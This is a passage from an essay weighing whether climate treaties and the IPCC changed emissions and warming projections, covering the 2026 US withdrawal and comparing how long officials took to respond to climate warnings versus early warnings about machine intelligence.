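The results are poor by governments' own standard. In the Paris Agreement they promised to keep warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C. UNEP's latest annual review, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), calls a larger breach of 1.5°C "imminent and unavoidable". On the best path still open, warming would peak at 1.7 to 1.8°C and then fall, but countries would have to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 45% between 2025 and 2035. Their new pledges, if all carried out, would cut emissions by 11 to 15%. Machines and other new methods for removing carbon dioxide from the air now offset less than 30 minutes' worth of fossil emissions each year.

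Carl Rasmussen, who studies machine learning at Cambridge, used only the Keeling curve in *Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide Growth Rate* (2025). He removed the seasonal cycle and calculated how fast the carbon dioxide concentration was rising. The rate was slightly under 1 ppm a year in the 1960s and 2.68 ppm a year in June 2025, the highest on record. It would have to fall to zero to stop further warming, and he finds "absolutely no hint in the data that this is happening".

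Rasmussen is right that the air shows no sign of success, but his measure would be slow to show one. If people held their emissions level from tomorrow, carbon dioxide would still rise by more than 2 ppm a year. Plants also take up less of it in some years, as they did in 2023 and 2024, which makes the rise look faster. The June average then rose by only 1.83 ppm between 2025 and 2026, according to NOAA's *Trends in CO2, CH4, N2O, SF6* (2026). A single year's rise, fast or slow, is poor evidence for either Rasmussen or the optimists.

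### The case that they changed the outcome

The 1992 convention committed its members to report their emissions and keep meeting, but it set no binding limits on those emissions. The meetings produced the Kyoto Protocol and then the Paris Agreement, under which each country sets its own pledge and faces no penalty for missing it. These treaties look weak if judged by their legal force, but their defenders point to changes in energy since then.

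The cost of electricity from large solar plants fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2023. UNEP reports that since 2015 solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, that fossil fuels have grown more slowly than people predicted, and that climate policies have had real effects. Total carbon dioxide emissions, including those from clearing forests, grew by 0.3% a year in the last decade, down from 1.7% a year in the decade before. Fossil emissions per person peaked at about 4.9 tons in 2012 and were 4.7 tons in 2024.

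Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) reports that growth in solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now offsets about two-thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise add. The remaining third prevents a lasting decline. Fossil emissions will probably dip by 0.4% in 2026, but largely because the conflict in Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz and people burned less oil. Total emissions for the year, including those from peat fires and forest loss, will be a record 43.3 billion tons.

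Projections of future warming have also come down. The IPCC's 1990 "business as usual" projection was for about 4°C above the pre-industrial level by the end of this century. Around the time of the Paris Agreement, comparable projections were 3 to 3.5°C. UNEP now projects 2.8°C under current policies, the same as in 2025. It projects 2.6°C if countries keep their pledges, about 0.1°C higher than the year before (Borenstein, 2026, *UN projections say world is losing ground*). UNEP attributes the increase to the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement and to revised estimates of past emissions.

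We can't credit the whole drop from 4°C to 2.8°C to the warnings. The 1990 projection assumed that countries would only partly carry out the Montreal Protocol on CFCs, which also trap heat, and it did not allow for the Soviet collapse. Solar power also became cheap partly for reasons other than climate change. From 2000, Germany guaranteed high prices for solar electricity, partly because of climate change and partly because many Germans wanted to close nuclear plants. Chinese companies then built enormous factories with help from their government, which wanted a new export industry and less dependence on foreign oil.

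Still, it is hard to believe that Germany would have paid so much for solar electricity if nobody had worried about carbon dioxide. Without those early customers, solar panels would probably have become cheap later than they did. The lenient version of the fourth sense is therefore partly true, though the effect came late. Emissions grew as fast in the quarter-century after 1988 as in the fifteen years before it, and most of the evidence of change is from the last decade.

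This also suggests how an institution can matter without the power to enforce anything. The IPCC and the yearly treaty meetings kept governments discussing climate change long enough that some of them paid to develop alternatives to fossil fuels. If solar power had stayed expensive, the same institutions would probably look like failures.

### The United States leaves

The United States, which proposed the IPCC partly to buy time, has now stopped taking part in it. On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered American agencies to withdraw from 66 international organisations and treaties, including the IPCC and the climate convention. His memorandum, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), lists the IPCC among bodies outside the United Nations, although two UN agencies founded it.

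The United States left the Paris Agreement on 27 January 2026. A month later it gave formal notice that it was also leaving the convention, which the Senate had approved in 1992 by 92 votes to none. According to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026), that withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027. No other country has announced that it will leave.

A country can't formally withdraw from the IPCC, but it can stop taking part. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the US exit reports that the United States missed a session for the first time in March 2025 and another that October, nominated no authors for the next assessment, and paid nothing that year. It had provided about 30% of all voluntary contributions in the panel's history, or roughly $67 million. The three main reports under way still have 55 authors from American institutions, who joined through other routes, and universities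 and charities are raising money for their travel.

Joanna Depledge, who studies climate negotiations at Cambridge, told Carbon Brief that an American exit ten years ago would have been a serious threat, but that "the climate treaties have already done their job" and the world is well on its way to using less carbon. She may be right about solar power, since Chinese factories don't need American consent to make panels. But the treaties have evidently not finished their job in the United States, where UNEP reports that emissions rose by 133 million tons in 2025, far more than in any other country, partly because power plants burned more coal.

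In October 2026 the IPCC's other members failed for the sixth time to agree on when to publish the next assessment. They also could not agree on a budget, which Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the meeting calls a "serious funding crisis". Many countries want all three of the assessment's reports in time for a review of the Paris Agreement in 2028. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have been among the most vocal in asking for the reports on impacts and on cutting emissions to come later. The dispute over timing began in 2024, before the Americans stopped attending, so their absence does not explain it, though it may explain much of the funding shortfall.

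A later president could bring the United States back. Some Democrats in Congress have started calling for a return to the Paris Agreement, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) notes that a country must belong to the convention to join the agreement. Lawyers disagree about whether the Senate's 1992 vote would still count.

### Counting the years

The common belief that climate officials acted quickly on their warning and AI officials slowly is true or false depending on when we start counting.

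| Starting point | Climate, to the IPCC in 1988 | Machine intelligence, to the Bletchley summit in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| First scientific statement of the idea | Arrhenius, 1896: 92 years | Turing, 1951: 72 years |
| Best-known early paper | Revelle and Suess, 1957: 31 years | Good, 1965: 58 years |
| Modern evidence | Charney's group, 1979: 9 years | First scaling laws for language models, 2020: 3 years |

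AI officials were faster than climate officials in the first and last rows and slower in the middle one. Mixing the rows widens the range of results. Climate officials were eight times as fast if the climate count starts from Charney and the AI count from Turing, while AI officials were about thirty times as fast if the counts start from Arrhenius and the scaling laws.

The figures also depend on the choice of end point. Britain opened an institute at Bletchley to test models, which is closer to Keeling's monitoring than to the IPCC. Keeling began measuring one year after Revelle and Suess's paper, while Britain's institute opened 58 years after Good's. If we instead use the UN panel of 2025, AI's closest equivalent to the IPCC, every figure in the last column increases by two years.

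None of the rows is a fair match. Arrhenius looked forward to a warmer world, so he gave officials no warning to heed, and Revelle and Suess's paper was not a warning either. Charney's group estimated an effect that might harm people. The scaling laws predict only how well a model will predict text, so an official could have read them in 2020 without learning of any danger.

We should count the years without an institution from the first real warning in each field. For climate, a reasonable choice is 1965, when President Johnson's science advisers reported that people might soon change the climate noticeably. For machine intelligence, it is Turing's talks of 1951, or Wiener's article of 1960 if Turing was joking. The wait was 23 years for climate and 63 to 72 years for machine intelligence. The familiar contrast is real on this count, but much smaller than 9 years against 72.

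Counting from Wiener's warning in 1960 is unfair to officials, who had no way then to tell whether it deserved more attention than any other alarming idea about the future. It is fairer to count their delay from when outsiders could first see a measurement of the cause growing. That was 1960 for carbon dioxide, when Keeling published his results, and 2018 for AI, when OpenAI published its chart of training compute. Officials then took 28 years to found the IPCC and five to open the first AI safety institute. The two starting points are comparable in that neither measurement showed any harm.

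Someone could object that this excuses officials for not knowing what they might have found out. Keeling had results in 1960 only because agencies had funded his measurements, and no agency funded anyone to look for signs that machines were becoming hard to control. The objection is good for the 2000s, when a few people were already asking for such research, but weaker for the 1960s, when it is unclear what researchers would have measured.

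A short delay can also be more dangerous than a long one if the activity is growing faster. Yearly fossil emissions grew about 2.3-fold between 1960 and 1988. At Epoch AI's lower estimate of fourfold growth a year, training compute grew about a thousandfold between 2018 and 2023. Officials responded to AI in less than a fifth of the time they took to respond to climate change, but by then training compute had grown far more than emissions had.
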